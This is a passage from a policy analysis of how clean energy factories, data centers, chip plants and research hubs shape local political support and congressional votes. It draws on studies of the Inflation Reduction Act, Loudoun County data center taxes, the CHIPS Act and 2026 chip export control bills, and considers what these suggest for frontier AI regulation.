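To see where people might have got this impression, the researchers collected public statements about 327 clean energy factories. Governors commented on far more of them than the White House did. Companies thanked governors and local officials more often than they thanked Biden or the act, perhaps to avoid taking sides between the parties. Republican governors commented on 59 percent of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. The White House may have deliberately said little, because a factory publicly linked to the president could become a partisan target. Introducing an interview with Gazmararian, Heatmap described a trade-off for Democrats between taking credit for the law and making it last.

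Republicans in Congress could praise a project and oppose the law that subsidized it. Climate Power, a group that campaigned for the act, counted 101 Republican statements supporting clean energy projects in *75 Congressional Republicans Vote No, But Took the Dough*. As Mayhew's account would predict, these Republicans had a reason to appear beside a factory but no reason to defend a tax credit that voters had never connected with it.

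In the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd describe seeing the same confusion at two Ford battery plants. Few places in the country could hope to gain more from a local investment. Ford expected the plant in Marshall, Michigan, to create 1,700 jobs, or one for every 78 people in the county. It expected 5,000 jobs, or one for every 22 residents, from the plant in Glendale, Kentucky, which it planned with the Korean company SK On.

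Most of the people Bergquist and Shepherd interviewed welcomed the jobs but thought state money had brought the plants. They had some reason to think so, because both states had spent decades trying to attract a manufacturer to these sites, and Ford announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, before Congress passed the act. Many also assumed Ford had invested too much to turn back, so they saw no danger in ending the federal credits. In December 2025 Ford announced that it would move both plants away from electric vehicle batteries and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

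Leaders of the construction and electrical unions were the exception. They understood how the act had helped them, but one had trouble persuading his members that Trump would undo it. Construction workers move from job to job and tend to be more loyal to their union than to any one employer, so they have less reason to fight for a particular plant. Most of the people who would work in the finished factories had not yet arrived.

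Opponents of the Michigan plant already lived nearby, and in August 2024 three candidates for the Marshall Township board won easily after campaigning against the incumbents' support for it. The Kentucky plant caused no similar backlash, perhaps because the state had bought the land more than two decades earlier and Glendale has no elected government of its own. The Michigan result resembles the fights over data centers, in which neighbors organize before the people who would benefit do.

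Members of Congress did little to explain the federal role. Debbie Stabenow, then a Democratic senator from Michigan, linked the Marshall plant to the act in one tweet, and Bergquist and Shepherd found no other legislator who linked either plant to federal support. The Republicans who represented the two areas criticized electric vehicle policy instead. One of them, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, called the act's spending "handouts to Democrats' climate activist cronies", according to The New Republic's *Republicans Are Rejoicing as They Gut a Bill That Benefits Red States*.

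Gazmararian and colleagues conclude that clean energy investment is more likely to affect policy through businesses than through voters, because a business knows which laws affect its profits and has a strong reason to lobby.

### What happened in the 2024 election

Several studies looked for an effect on the presidential election of 2024, in which Kamala Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. They tested different things:

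- Bergquist and Shepherd compared the votes of people in counties that had gained clean energy factories with those of people in similar counties that had not.
- Miao, Finnegan and Andersson (2026), in *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth*, used difference-in-differences to compare counties that received investment because of the act with counties that didn't. They gave more weight to comparison counties that closely resembled the others, and they also examined races for Congress and governor.
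- Pike (2025), in *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment*, followed 993 counties, all of which had at least an announced project. He compared those where companies had started building with those where they had not, which partly removes the problem that companies prefer certain kinds of places. He looked separately at "doubly-pressured" counties, which had both above-average exposure to Chinese imports and above-average industrial emissions.
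- *Unrequited Love* examined a bonus credit for projects in "energy communities", which are mostly places with ties to coal, oil or gas. The study compared places that narrowly qualified for the bonus with places that narrowly missed it.
- The Center for American Progress related the change in each county's vote since 2020 to its number of announced projects. It included projects under the 2021 infrastructure law and the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chip factories.

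| Study | Estimated effect on the Democratic presidential vote |
|---|---|
| Bergquist and Shepherd | No detectable effect |
| Miao and colleagues | No consistent effect |
| Pike | No clear effect overall, but a gain of 2 to 3 points in doubly pressured counties |
| *Unrequited Love* | A loss of 0.39 points, with a plausible range from 0.02 to 0.78 |
| Center for American Progress | A gain of 0.11 points in a county with four projects, the median number |

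These results conflict less than they seem to. About a third of Pike's counties were doubly pressured. If Democrats gained 3 points in those counties and nothing elsewhere, the average gain would be about 1 point, which matches his estimate for the whole sample. He can't distinguish that estimate from zero, so a study that looked only at the average would report no effect.

The Democratic gains Pike found came mainly from counties with high emissions from manufacturing, while counties with high emissions from fossil fuels either didn't change or moved toward the Republicans. A steel town can use a subsidy to modernize its mill, but a coal town may see a solar farm as a replacement for its mine. The energy community bonus applied mostly to places like the coal town, so a small loss for Democrats there is compatible with a gain in factory counties. *Unrequited Love* also measured whether a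 place qualified for the bonus, and some qualifying places may have received no project.

The Center for American Progress counted roads and other public works, which people can use whether or not they get a job from them. Infrastructure projects had a somewhat larger estimated effect than factories, and in one of the two datasets the effect of factories was indistinguishable from zero. The method is also weaker than the others at separating a project's effect from other changes in counties that attracted many projects.

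Except in Pike's doubly pressured counties, the estimated effects are tiny. In a county with 100,000 voters, 0.11 percentage points is 110 votes, and 0.39 is 390. Pike's larger effect was also very local. In Michigan, it faded with distance from the project, even within a county. Whatever its size, a gain for Democrats would give a Republican member of Congress little reason to protect the law that produced it, unless she could claim the credit herself.

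All five studies covered an election held just over two years after the act passed, when many factories were unfinished. Josh Freed of the think tank Third Way told Grist that the investment had not yet become part of the fabric of communities "in a way that would freak people out if it disappeared". Coal had generations to become part of local life. Shale gas had only a few years, but its producers paid landowners directly, whereas a manufacturer's tax credit doesn't pay residents directly.

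### When solar factories beat party loyalty

In 2023 local clean energy interests did persuade some members to vote against their party. The Biden administration had blocked new tariffs on imported solar panels that might have come from Chinese firms, and the House voted on a resolution to overturn that decision. Most American solar factories stood to gain from the tariffs because they compete with imports, but companies that install panels often buy imported ones and stood to lose.

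The resolution passed with 221 votes. Nathan Mariano, who analyzed the vote for CSIS, found that party explained most of it, as usual. But 12 of the 206 Democrats who voted supported the tariffs, against their own president, and solar factories in their districts helped predict which ones. Each factory in a district more than doubled the likelihood that its representative would vote for tariffs. These Democrats said they wanted to protect American solar manufacturing. The number of solar developers in a district had no clear relationship with the vote, although the eight Republicans who opposed the tariffs also mentioned local solar businesses.

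Twelve members are only about 6 percent of the Democrats who voted, but twelve Republican defectors would easily have defeated the tax bill in May 2025. Mariano suggests several reasons why defection was easier in 2023. The resolution covered a single subject, so a member could support a local factory without holding up the party's whole agenda. The solar industry was divided and neither side clearly represented fossil fuels, so voting either way did not identify a member as for or against clean energy. Biden had also promised to veto the resolution, and did, so Democrats could support a local factory without changing the policy.

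Other votes suggest that members of Congress have more freedom when an industry is divided. In 2021, some large oil and gas companies supported limits on methane while smaller ones opposed them, and some Republicans voted with the Democrats or abstained. Nuclear power, which divides environmentalists, kept its federal support in the 2025 law.

A separate bill on frontier AI would give members some of the same freedom. Its sponsors could come from both parties, as they do now, and AI companies disagree about regulation, so a member could side with a local employer without defying the party. A member might then vote against the bill because the district has a large campus, or for it because people living near the campus are furious. Party leaders could remove most of that freedom by putting the same provisions into a budget bill, as they did with the repeal of the clean energy credits. If they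 put a strict safety law in such a package, party pressure could also lead a member with 4,000 data center jobs in the district to vote for it, just as Carter voted to end the credits.

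## What a data center brings to the place that hosts it

Even when party leaders let members of Congress vote with their districts, a data center will affect a member's vote only if it leaves enough people in the district clearly better or worse off. Careful estimates of data centers' effects on local economies began to appear only in 2026. They all show that data centers create some local jobs, but the estimated number varies widely.

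### Jobs, house prices and water

Companies put data centers in counties with cheap land, plentiful power and good fiber-optic connections, and many of those counties were growing before the data centers arrived. A simple comparison of counties with and without data centers would therefore overstate how much growth the data centers caused.

*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) uses a shift-share design to get around this problem. The "share" measures how well placed a county was, years earlier, to attract data centers. The "shift" is the industry's growth in other countries, which no single American county could have caused. The researchers multiplied the two to predict how much data center business a county would gain for reasons unrelated to its own recent economy, then checked whether counties with more predicted data center growth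 also gained more jobs and businesses.

In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, one share was a county's closeness to a junction on the long-distance fiber network, and the matching shift was the growth of data center revenue in China. When Chinese revenue surges, demand for computing is probably rising everywhere, so the method predicts more data center growth in a county 5 miles from a junction than in one 100 miles away. The other share was the county's part of the nation's urban college-educated population in 1980, and its shift was revenue growth outside China and the United States.

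The table shows the estimated effect of a county's total data center revenue growing to about 2.7 times its earlier level (one unit on a logarithmic scale). All changes are measured from 1995, and the larger percentages are rough. The last column compares counties only with others in the same state.

| Outcome | By 2005 | By 2020 | By 2020, within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 2.2% (weak evidence) | 3.9% | No clear effect |
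| Data-processing jobs | No clear effect | 29% | 25% |
| Construction jobs | 60% | 7% | No clear effect |
| Business establishments | 2.6% | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| House prices, as a share of the 1995 price | 24% | 18% | 14% |

The construction boom was large but temporary. Its effect on jobs was still 47 percent in 2010 but had fallen to 5 percent by 2015. Data-processing jobs came later and lasted, but they make up less than 1 percent of all jobs in a county.

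Electricity prices also rose at every horizon. The paper presents the effect as 0.7 percent by 2005 and 0.9 percent by 2020, which is probably too low. In the same data, the average county's electricity price appears to rise by less than 4 percent in 25 years, but the national average rose by about half. The figures therefore look like dollars per kilowatt-hour rather than percentages, which would make the 2020 effect nearly a cent per kilowatt-hour. In either unit, the effect disappears when counties are compared only with others in the same state.

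The second share is a weak point because counties with many college graduates in 1980 might have gained jobs and seen house prices rise even without data centers. In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced both shares with measures of where the terrain made long fiber routes cheap to build, often along railroads, and where a data center could connect to them. The new prediction does not systematically match how counties were doing before the boom, which makes the results more believable. The revised paper still finds lasting gains in jobs and businesses, early gains in construction, and higher house prices, but electricity prices now rise only at longer horizons. It also adds water use as an outcome and finds a sustained increase in the amount that public water systems withdraw.

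Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* summarizes work by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, who compared places that got a data center with places where a developer announced one and then canceled it. In the decade after a first large data center opened, data-processing jobs rose by 56 percent and telecommunications jobs by 43 percent. Both industries are small in most counties, so the typical gain was only about 100 to 200 jobs. Wages didn't change, and home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent. An earlier version, which appeared in *Site Selection*, had found that total private employment rose by 4 to 5 percent and wages by 3 to 4 percent. Bahar and Wright revised those findings after they enlarged their sample.

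Writing in Fortune (2026), Yue and Zeng reported that local employment rose by about 0.9 percent in the first three years after a county's first data center opened and by roughly 3.5 percent in the longer term. In a county with 50,000 jobs, 3.5 percent would be 1,750 jobs, about ten times Bahar and Wright's estimate. Counties where projects were canceled seem a better comparison than other similar counties, because a developer had at least wanted to build there, so Bahar and Wright's smaller estimate deserves more weight.

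The two sets of results may differ less for rural places. In *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*, published in the Athens Independent, Yue and Zeng say that the wider gains are strong in metropolitan counties, but that the wider job gains are minimal in many rural ones. A rural county has fewer suppliers and engineers for a data center to hire, so more of its spending goes elsewhere.

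Higher house prices help owners and hurt renters. They also run counter to the common fear that a data center will lower the value of nearby homes. Bisnow's *Reports Find Data Centers Don't Lower Nearby Home Prices, Despite Widespread Concern* describes a George Mason University study of 2023 home sales in northern Virginia that found no negative effect. But northern Virginia has many well-paid buyers and little spare land, so a farmhouse next to an isolated data center might still lose value.

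### Construction crews and permanent staff

Meta expected to need about 5,000 construction workers at the peak for its campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, which would have 300 to 500 permanent jobs. In Abilene, Texas, about 1,500 people were building the first part of OpenAI's Stargate campus in early 2025, and the finished buildings were expected to employ around 100. Both sites therefore have at least ten construction workers for every permanent job. Even if the Louisiana campus employs 500 people, its original $10 billion budget comes to $20 million per permanent job.

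State requirements are lower still. In Texas, the owner of a data center larger than 100,000 square feet can qualify for a sales tax exemption by promising 20 well-paid jobs and $200 million of investment over five years, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Larger sites must promise 40 jobs and $500 million. State auditors had checked 20 of the 138 qualified data centers by July 2026 and found that six had broken the terms, at least four of them by not creating the promised jobs.

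Construction workers can fill a hearing room while a developer is seeking approval, but most of them leave when the campus is finished. Loudoun County is a rare exception because continuous building has given it a lasting construction workforce. *Data Centers in Loudoun*, a primer from the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group, quotes the county's economic development department as saying that data center construction there has not stopped for a single day in more than 14 years.

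Most host regions won't have that. What remains in them after the crews leave is mainly a taxable building full of taxable computers.

### Property taxes in Loudoun County

Loudoun has more than 250 data centers. A presentation by the head of the county's economic development office (Rizer, 2025) shows that they supply 38 percent of general fund revenue from less than 3 percent of the land. By 2026 they provided 45 percent of all local taxes and 69 percent of that year's increase, according to the *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) by Loudoun Coalition, a civic group that wants the county to depend less on data centers.

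Computers bring in more tax revenue than buildings of the same value. Loudoun County taxes data center equipment at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value and real estate at $0.805, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. Servers that the county values at $1 billion therefore bring in $41.5 million a year, while houses with the same total value bring in about $8 million. Unlike servers, houses also bring families who need schools and parks.

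The county's real estate tax rate has fallen from $1.285 per $100 in fiscal 2012 to $0.805. For the owner of a $750,000 house, the difference is $3,600 a year. Data centers don't explain all of the drop, because rising house values also let a county collect the same amount at a lower rate. The rate did not change in 2026, for example, but Blue Ridge Leader reports that officials expected the average homeowner's bill to rise by $141.

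This income is less steady than a tax on houses because servers lose value quickly and the county depends on companies to keep replacing them. One year Loudoun overestimated its revenue because companies upgraded equipment more slowly than it expected, mainly due to problems with the electricity grid, according to Data Center Dynamics. The supervisors set up a reserve in 2023 to protect the budget from these swings. The proposed budget for fiscal 2026 put $47.7 million into it, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*.

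Few places can expect Loudoun's results. In 2024 JLARC, the research agency of Virginia's legislature, found that data centers supplied between less than 1 percent and 31 percent of local revenue in five localities with fairly mature data center markets, according to Augusta Free Press. The outcome depends on how many data centers come, what else a place can tax, and what its officials give up to attract them. One local official interviewed for *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, warned that with overly generous incentives "you're taking away the main reason you would want to get them".

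Small places can still gain a lot. Louisa County, Virginia, cut its personal property tax rate by 15 percent, from $2.43 to $2.07 per $100, while data centers there were under construction, Cville Right Now reported. Richland Parish has collected so much from Meta's project that some teachers received bonuses of up to $50,000, according to SAN's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*. A bonus of that size is much easier to notice than a lower tax rate. But if much of the parish's revenue from the project comes from taxes on construction purchases, it will shrink when construction ends.

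### State tax breaks and electricity bills

A county can profit from a data center while its state loses money. Texas exempts qualifying data centers from its 6.25 percent sales tax on servers, cooling systems, software and electricity. To qualify, a company must spend at least $200 million and create at least 20 jobs. A company that spent the minimum entirely on otherwise taxable equipment would save $12.5 million, or $625,000 per required job, not counting savings on electricity.

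When lawmakers created Texas's tax exemption for data centers in 2013, they expected it to cost about $14.6 million over two years. Three years ago, the state comptroller projected a cost of about $180 million for a two-year budget, The Texas Tribune reported in April. The comptroller now projects $3.3 billion for the 2028–29 budget period, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas Senate Lawmakers Reexamine Data Center Tax Breaks*. That figure may be too low, because the comptroller expects to certify about ten more data centers each month.

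Without the exemption, a company might have built in another state and paid none of this money. The industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, told Texas senators that repealing the exemption could end the state's rise as a place to build. It cited a PwC study it had commissioned, which found that data centers directly supported more than 103,000 Texas jobs in 2024. But Brookings reports that incentives amount to only about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with the largest cloud and AI campuses, and that power, land and fiber determine where those campuses go. For data centers that rent space to other companies, the figure is 62 percent, so repeal could drive more of those away.

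The exemption will cost each of some 31 million Texans an average of about $53 a year. Governor Greg Abbott and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, both Republicans, have raised concerns about the exemption or suggested ending it, even though Olson's argument suggests that taxpayers would hardly notice the cost and that the industry would win easily. Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, voted for the exemption in 2013 and now promises a bill to reform or repeal it. Warner and Thornton (2026), two lawyers who advise companies, expect it to be a major target in 2027, even for existing projects. Taxpayers are poorly organized, but the legislators who write the budget notice the $3.3 billion in lost revenue on their behalf.

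Virginia's tax exemption for data center equipment cost $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025. Loudoun County, which collects its own taxes on the equipment, is divided over the exemption. The Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* calls for an end to it, and a county supervisor, Laura TeKrony, said it "should be phased out", according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. These local politicians are accepting some risk to the county's main source of income, because Loudoun would lose equipment taxes if repeal led companies to put their next servers in another state.

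Data centers also raise electricity costs for people outside the places that host them. In the region served by PJM, which runs the grid for 65 million people in 13 states, the cost of securing enough power supply rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. Brookings reports that data centers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase. Their share is about $8 billion, or roughly $125 per person in the region, although businesses pay part of it. Loudoun, which is in the region, keeps the property taxes from its data centers, while customers in Ohio and New Jersey help pay for the power.

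Data centers do not have to raise bills. A large new customer can pay part of a utility's fixed costs for lines and equipment, which leaves less for everyone else to pay. Bills go up when the new customer needs power plants or lines that cost more than it pays. SAN reports that, where Yue and Zeng could measure the effect cleanly, prices rose by about 5 percent after a data center arrived, while other recent studies found no increase or modest decreases for some customers. These results probably depend on how much spare power a region had and how its regulators divided the cost. The PJM figures are more recent than most of the data in these studies, and they suggest that the risk of higher bills grows once spare capacity runs out.

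### Who gains and who pays

The table lists the main groups and how likely each is to act politically. The entries describe a typical large data center, and individual places will differ.

| Group | Gain or loss | Organized? | Lives in the host region? | Stake lasts after construction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County government and schools | Gain tax revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes, if companies keep replacing equipment |
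| Landowners who sell | Gain one large payment | Rarely | Often, until the sale | No |
| Building trades | Gain wages | Yes, through unions and contractors | Some do, but many travel | Only if another project follows |
| Utilities | Gain sales and returns on new lines | Yes | They operate there, but most owners live elsewhere | Yes |
| Permanent staff | Gain wages | Rarely | Mostly | Yes |
| Nearby residents | Suffer noise, traffic and loss of open land | Often, during a siting fight | Yes | Yes |
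| Electricity customers | Risk higher bills | Weakly, through consumer advocates | Mostly not | Yes |
| Other state taxpayers | Lose sales tax revenue | Weakly | Mostly not | Yes, while the exemption lasts |

Pollution also harms a group of people who are hard to show in a table. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimated that generating electricity for data centers causes about $25 billion in damage from air pollution and greenhouse gases, with 30 percent of it in Texas and Virginia. People who live downwind of a power plant may not know that it supplies a data center two counties away.

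Only the county, its schools and the utility are well organized, present in the host region and certain to have a stake in the data centers after construction ends. They can lobby, but they have few votes of their own, and the data centers employ few permanent staff. Homeowners who benefit from a lower tax rate are far more numerous, but they may give the data centers no more credit than people near battery plants gave the climate law.

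An operating data center creates a constituency of budget officials and businesses, with few employees. Its politics are closer to the part of Alaska's politics that rests on oil revenue than to those of a coal town. Local business groups can speak for this constituency. The Loudoun Chamber, for example, opposed a new state tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers, warning that sudden changes for one industry would threaten investment in others. Under that tax, a data center using 100 megawatts around the clock would owe about $9.6 million a year.

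### Whether tax dependence creates defenders

If Loudoun County lost all its data center revenue, other taxpayers would have to pay about 80 percent more to replace it. The county's supervisors have still made new data centers steadily harder to build. In March 2025 they voted 7 to 2, with support from both parties, to end automatic approval for projects that met the zoning rules, according to D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom*. Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026) reports that in July 2026 they voted 6 to 1 to study a pause on new applications, even though the county attorney had told them that Virginia allows moratoriums only in narrow circumstances.

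On November 17, leaders in Loudoun County, Virginia, approved a data center pause. Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, reports that it lasts 10 months. Cornfield (2026), in *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, reports that it lasts 12 months and also covers electrical substations.

In News from the States' *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026), Juli Briskman, the supervisor who proposed the pause, credited data centers with helping the county to fully fund its schools and pay for housing and a $16 million crisis center. But she also said that residents saw no balance between the money and the harm, and she wanted less of the industry partly because the county had become "fiscally over reliant" on it.

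Neighboring Prince William County has also become less welcoming. It nearly doubled its tax rate on computer equipment, from $2.15 per $100 to $3.70 and then $4.15 (Prince William County, 2025). Its board, which used to welcome data centers, later voted 8 to 0 against rezoning land for more of them, and its chair worried about "putting all of our eggs in one basket", News from the States reported. Hanover County, also in Virginia, rejected a campus by one vote even though it would have brought in an estimated $901 million in property taxes (Janney, 2026, *Hanover supervisors reject 430-acre data center campus*). Yue and Zeng likewise found opposition more common where data centers already operate, though they caution that some of it may reflect broader anxiety about AI.

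None of these votes threatened the revenue a county was already receiving. A pause on applications leaves existing data centers in place, and a higher tax rate on their equipment brings in more money as long as the companies stay. A county that depends on data centers can therefore oppose new ones without losing its current revenue. It would have much more to lose from a law that left its existing buildings half empty or led companies to replace their servers less often, and its officials would probably fight such a law whatever they thought of new construction. Loudoun's supervisors have not yet faced one, and the county's congressman, Suhas Subramanyam, has sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which poses no obvious risk to the county's tax base.

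A poorer place with a single campus would have fewer alternatives. Loudoun is a rich suburb of Washington that could attract other employers, and its budget doesn't depend on any one of its 250 data centers, whereas Richland Parish's budget could depend on one company. Teachers there already know how much the company's taxes can add to their pay, and unlike the construction crews, they will still live in the parish when the campus is finished.

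## Chip factories, research hubs and company headquarters

A data center brings its host region tax revenue but few jobs. Chip factories, research centers and company offices offer people careers, so residents have more reason to defend them. If lasting jobs turn a region against regulation, we would expect politicians from regions with these sites to oppose limits on chip sales or AI models.

### Jobs at chip factories

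The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for domestic chipmaking, and a tax credit covered 25 percent of what companies spent on new factories. The table compares three of the largest chip sites with Meta's campus in Louisiana. The chip figures come from the companies' plans around the time of their federal awards in late 2024.

| Site | Planned investment | Permanent jobs | Investment per job |
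|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona (three factories) | $65 billion | 6,000 | $11 million |
| Micron, New York (four factories) | $100 billion | 9,000 | $11 million |
| Intel, Ohio (two factories) | $28 billion | 3,000 | $9 million |
| Meta data center, Louisiana | $10 billion | up to 500 | $20 million or more |

The chip sites would employ at least 6 to 18 times as many people as the Meta campus, mostly because they are bigger investments. Per dollar, a chip factory creates only about twice as many permanent jobs. All three sites would be far above the 300-job threshold in the earlier illustration, and their technicians and engineers would settle nearby.

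Many of these jobs are years away. Micron's 9,000 jobs depend on about two decades of construction. In early 2025, when politicians had to decide whether to defend the act, TSMC was the only company of the three with a new factory in production, so local support in New York and Ohio was based on what the companies had promised.

### Trump's call to end the CHIPS Act

On March 4, 2025, President Trump told Congress that the CHIPS Act was "a horrible, horrible thing" and asked Speaker Mike Johnson to use the remaining money to reduce the debt (Bloomberg Government, *Trump calls for end to Chip Act subsidies*, 2025). Eight days later, the White House repeated that he wanted a full repeal (The Washington Times, 2025).

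Democrats defended the law, but so did Republicans from states with chip projects. John Cornyn and Michael McCaul of Texas, who had introduced an early version, said that it created jobs and strengthened national security, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Bay News 9 (2025) reported that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, and its new senator, Jon Husted, also defended it. Husted was not in Congress when the act passed, but he had helped bring Intel to Ohio as lieutenant governor. Todd Young of Indiana, the lead Republican on the law, said that Trump's demand had surprised him.

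Tom Cole of Oklahoma, a state with no major chip factory, voted for the act in 2022 but showed less interest than Husted in defending it. He told NOTUS that "it doesn't matter what happened last Congress" (*No One Is Jumping to Meet Trump's Call*). The contrast fits the idea that politicians are more likely to defend the act if their state has a chip factory, but two politicians are a small sample.

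Congress has not repealed the CHIPS Act. *Where the CHIPS Fell* (2025), an article in a University of Michigan student journal, predicted that it would survive, arguing that most of the jobs were in Republican areas. Analysts had made the same argument about the clean energy credits, but Republicans ended those in the summer of 2025.

The two laws differed in several ways besides their factories. Unlike the Inflation Reduction Act, the CHIPS Act had passed with Republican votes, 24 in the House and 17 in the Senate. Its supporters could also present chips as a matter of national security. Repealing its grants would probably have needed 60 votes in the Senate, as Thom Tillis of North Carolina pointed out in The Hill's *GOP lawmakers balk at Trump's call to repeal CHIPS Act*. A simple majority could end a tax credit.

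Republicans could have ended the chip tax credit in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act along with the clean energy credits, but they raised it from 25 to 35 percent, so the Senate's rules don't explain what happened to it. The same members helped chip factories and hurt battery factories on the same day. The number of jobs can't explain the difference either, because Buddy Carter's district had more jobs tied to the clean energy law than Intel had promised in Ohio. Lasting jobs seem to protect a subsidy when the party has no strong reason to oppose it.

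### What became of the grants

Congress kept the law, but the administration changed the terms of some grants. Intel's award was the largest. In August 2025 the government converted $5.7 billion in unpaid grants, plus $3.2 billion from a defense program, into a stake of about 10 percent in the company. According to The Next Web's *US government's Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B*, the government also dropped the original conditions, including labor agreements for construction, limits on stock buybacks and Intel's promise to invest $100 billion of its own money. Construction unions lost protections they had won under the law, and no member of Congress had to vote against them.

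TSMC and Micron did not have to give the government shares. According to Tom's Hardware, an official said the government did not want shares in companies that were increasing their American investment. TSMC had announced another $100 billion for Arizona at the White House the day before Trump's speech. Micron also expanded its plans, and the government added $275 million to its award, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. Twelve other companies had signed preliminary agreements for 18 projects, but as of June 2026 public records did not show whether any had received a final award.

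Ohio's Republicans helped to save the law. Intel still slowed construction of its two factories in the state and pushed their completion to 2030 or later, according to ETCentric's *U.S. Is Taking 10 Percent Intel Stake in Equity for Grants Deal*. Members of Congress can defend a program and still have little control over when the jobs arrive.

### Votes on chip exports

Export controls on chips are the nearest thing to a limit on computing power that Congress has voted on recently. They restrict foreign access to American technology and leave American developers free to build what they like, so they are not safety regulation. But they do cost some chip companies sales, which might lead members from chip-making districts to oppose them. Four bills tested this in 2026:

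- The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control foreign use of restricted chips through cloud services. The House passed it by 369 to 22 in January, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).
- The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, an advanced line from Nvidia, and let Congress block other sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 to 2, with one member voting present, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).
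- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track where exported chips go. The committee approved it by 42 to 0 in March, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales to China of the machines that make chips and press allied countries to do the same. The committee approved it by 36 to 8 in April, according to WTFVote's *MATCH Act*, a page on a vote-tracking site.

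Such lopsided votes leave little room for local differences. All 22 House members who voted against the cloud bill were Republicans (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 2683 Passes in House*, 2026), although districts with chip factories elect members of both parties. The two votes against the AI Overwatch Act came from Georgia and Kentucky, which are not chipmaking centers. Axios reported that Trump's base saw the bill as undermining his authority, and Andy Barr, who cast the Kentucky vote, was running in a Republican Senate primary at the time. Loyalty to the president explains these votes better than local industry does.

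Members from states with chip factories often supported the controls. McCaul, who had defended the CHIPS Act for the sake of Texas jobs, cosponsored the AI Overwatch Act and spoke for the MATCH Act in committee. Two Ohio Republicans, Warren Davidson and Max Miller, also cosponsored the AI Overwatch Act. They risked little at home, because a factory in Ohio would not lose work if Nvidia could no longer sell the H200, an older chip, to China. Nvidia reported that H200 sales made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in one quarter of 2026.

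Micron, a local employer, seems to have increased support for the restrictions in the MATCH Act. The company makes memory chips and competes with two fast-growing Chinese companies that the bill would cut off from foreign equipment. Freifeld reported in *Micron pushes US Congress to crack down on chip tool sales* that Micron was a driving force behind the bill and that its chief executive had met privately with members of the House committee. John Mannion, a Democrat whose district includes Micron's New York site, was one of the original cosponsors. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), a statement from Rep. Michael Baumgartner's office, Mannion promised to protect the future of American memory chip manufacturing. Jim Risch of Idaho, where Micron has its headquarters, cosponsored the Senate version with New York's Chuck Schumer,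 and Russ Fulcher of Idaho joined the House bill.

Companies that make chipmaking machines have the opposite interest. Lam Research earned 43 percent of its revenue from China in one recent quarter, and Applied Materials expected to lose at least $600 million in Chinese sales in fiscal 2026, according to The Next Web. Both are based in Silicon Valley. The MATCH Act drew a larger share of no votes than the other three bills. This could reflect the toolmakers' lobbying, though the Dutch government also objected to the bill on behalf of ASML, the largest Dutch toolmaker.

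Some members took a gentler approach. Greg Stanton, a Democrat from the Phoenix area, proposed that agencies review, "in direct consultation with the semiconductor industry", whether chip export controls were working, according to his office. His cosponsor, Darrell Issa of California, had voted present on the AI Overwatch Act. Their bill passed the committee unanimously. Stanton said he wanted stronger controls, but a review also gives local companies a chance to argue for changes without asking their representative to vote against a popular restriction.

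Nvidia had more success by working through the White House. In 2025, with White House backing, it successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the annual defense bill. Nvidia designs chips but owns no factories, so it won without a large payroll in many districts. A year later, congressional leaders agreed to add the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH acts to the next defense bill. Tim Scott of South Carolina, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on December 3, 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The ban on Blackwell sales would last at least 18 months. Chip factories were in much the same places in both years, so their locations can't explain why the leaders dropped one measure and accepted the others.

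### Research hubs and research budgets

Government research money can reach places that will never get a chip factory. In *Jump-Starting America* (2019), the economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson made the political case for spreading it more widely. Federal spending on research and development had fallen from nearly 2 percent of the economy in the mid-1960s to about 0.7 percent. One reason, they argue, is that the benefits went increasingly to a few expensive coastal cities, which left taxpayers elsewhere with little reason to support it. They proposed spending about $100 billion a year, much of it on new research centers in other parts of the country, which would give more voters and legislators a stake in public science. They listed 102 metropolitan areas in 36 states with enough educated workers and affordable housing.

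Like Weingast's account of local projects, this predicts support for the spending itself, but not opposition to safety regulation. Some laboratories would even gain from such regulation, because they would get work developing the tests.

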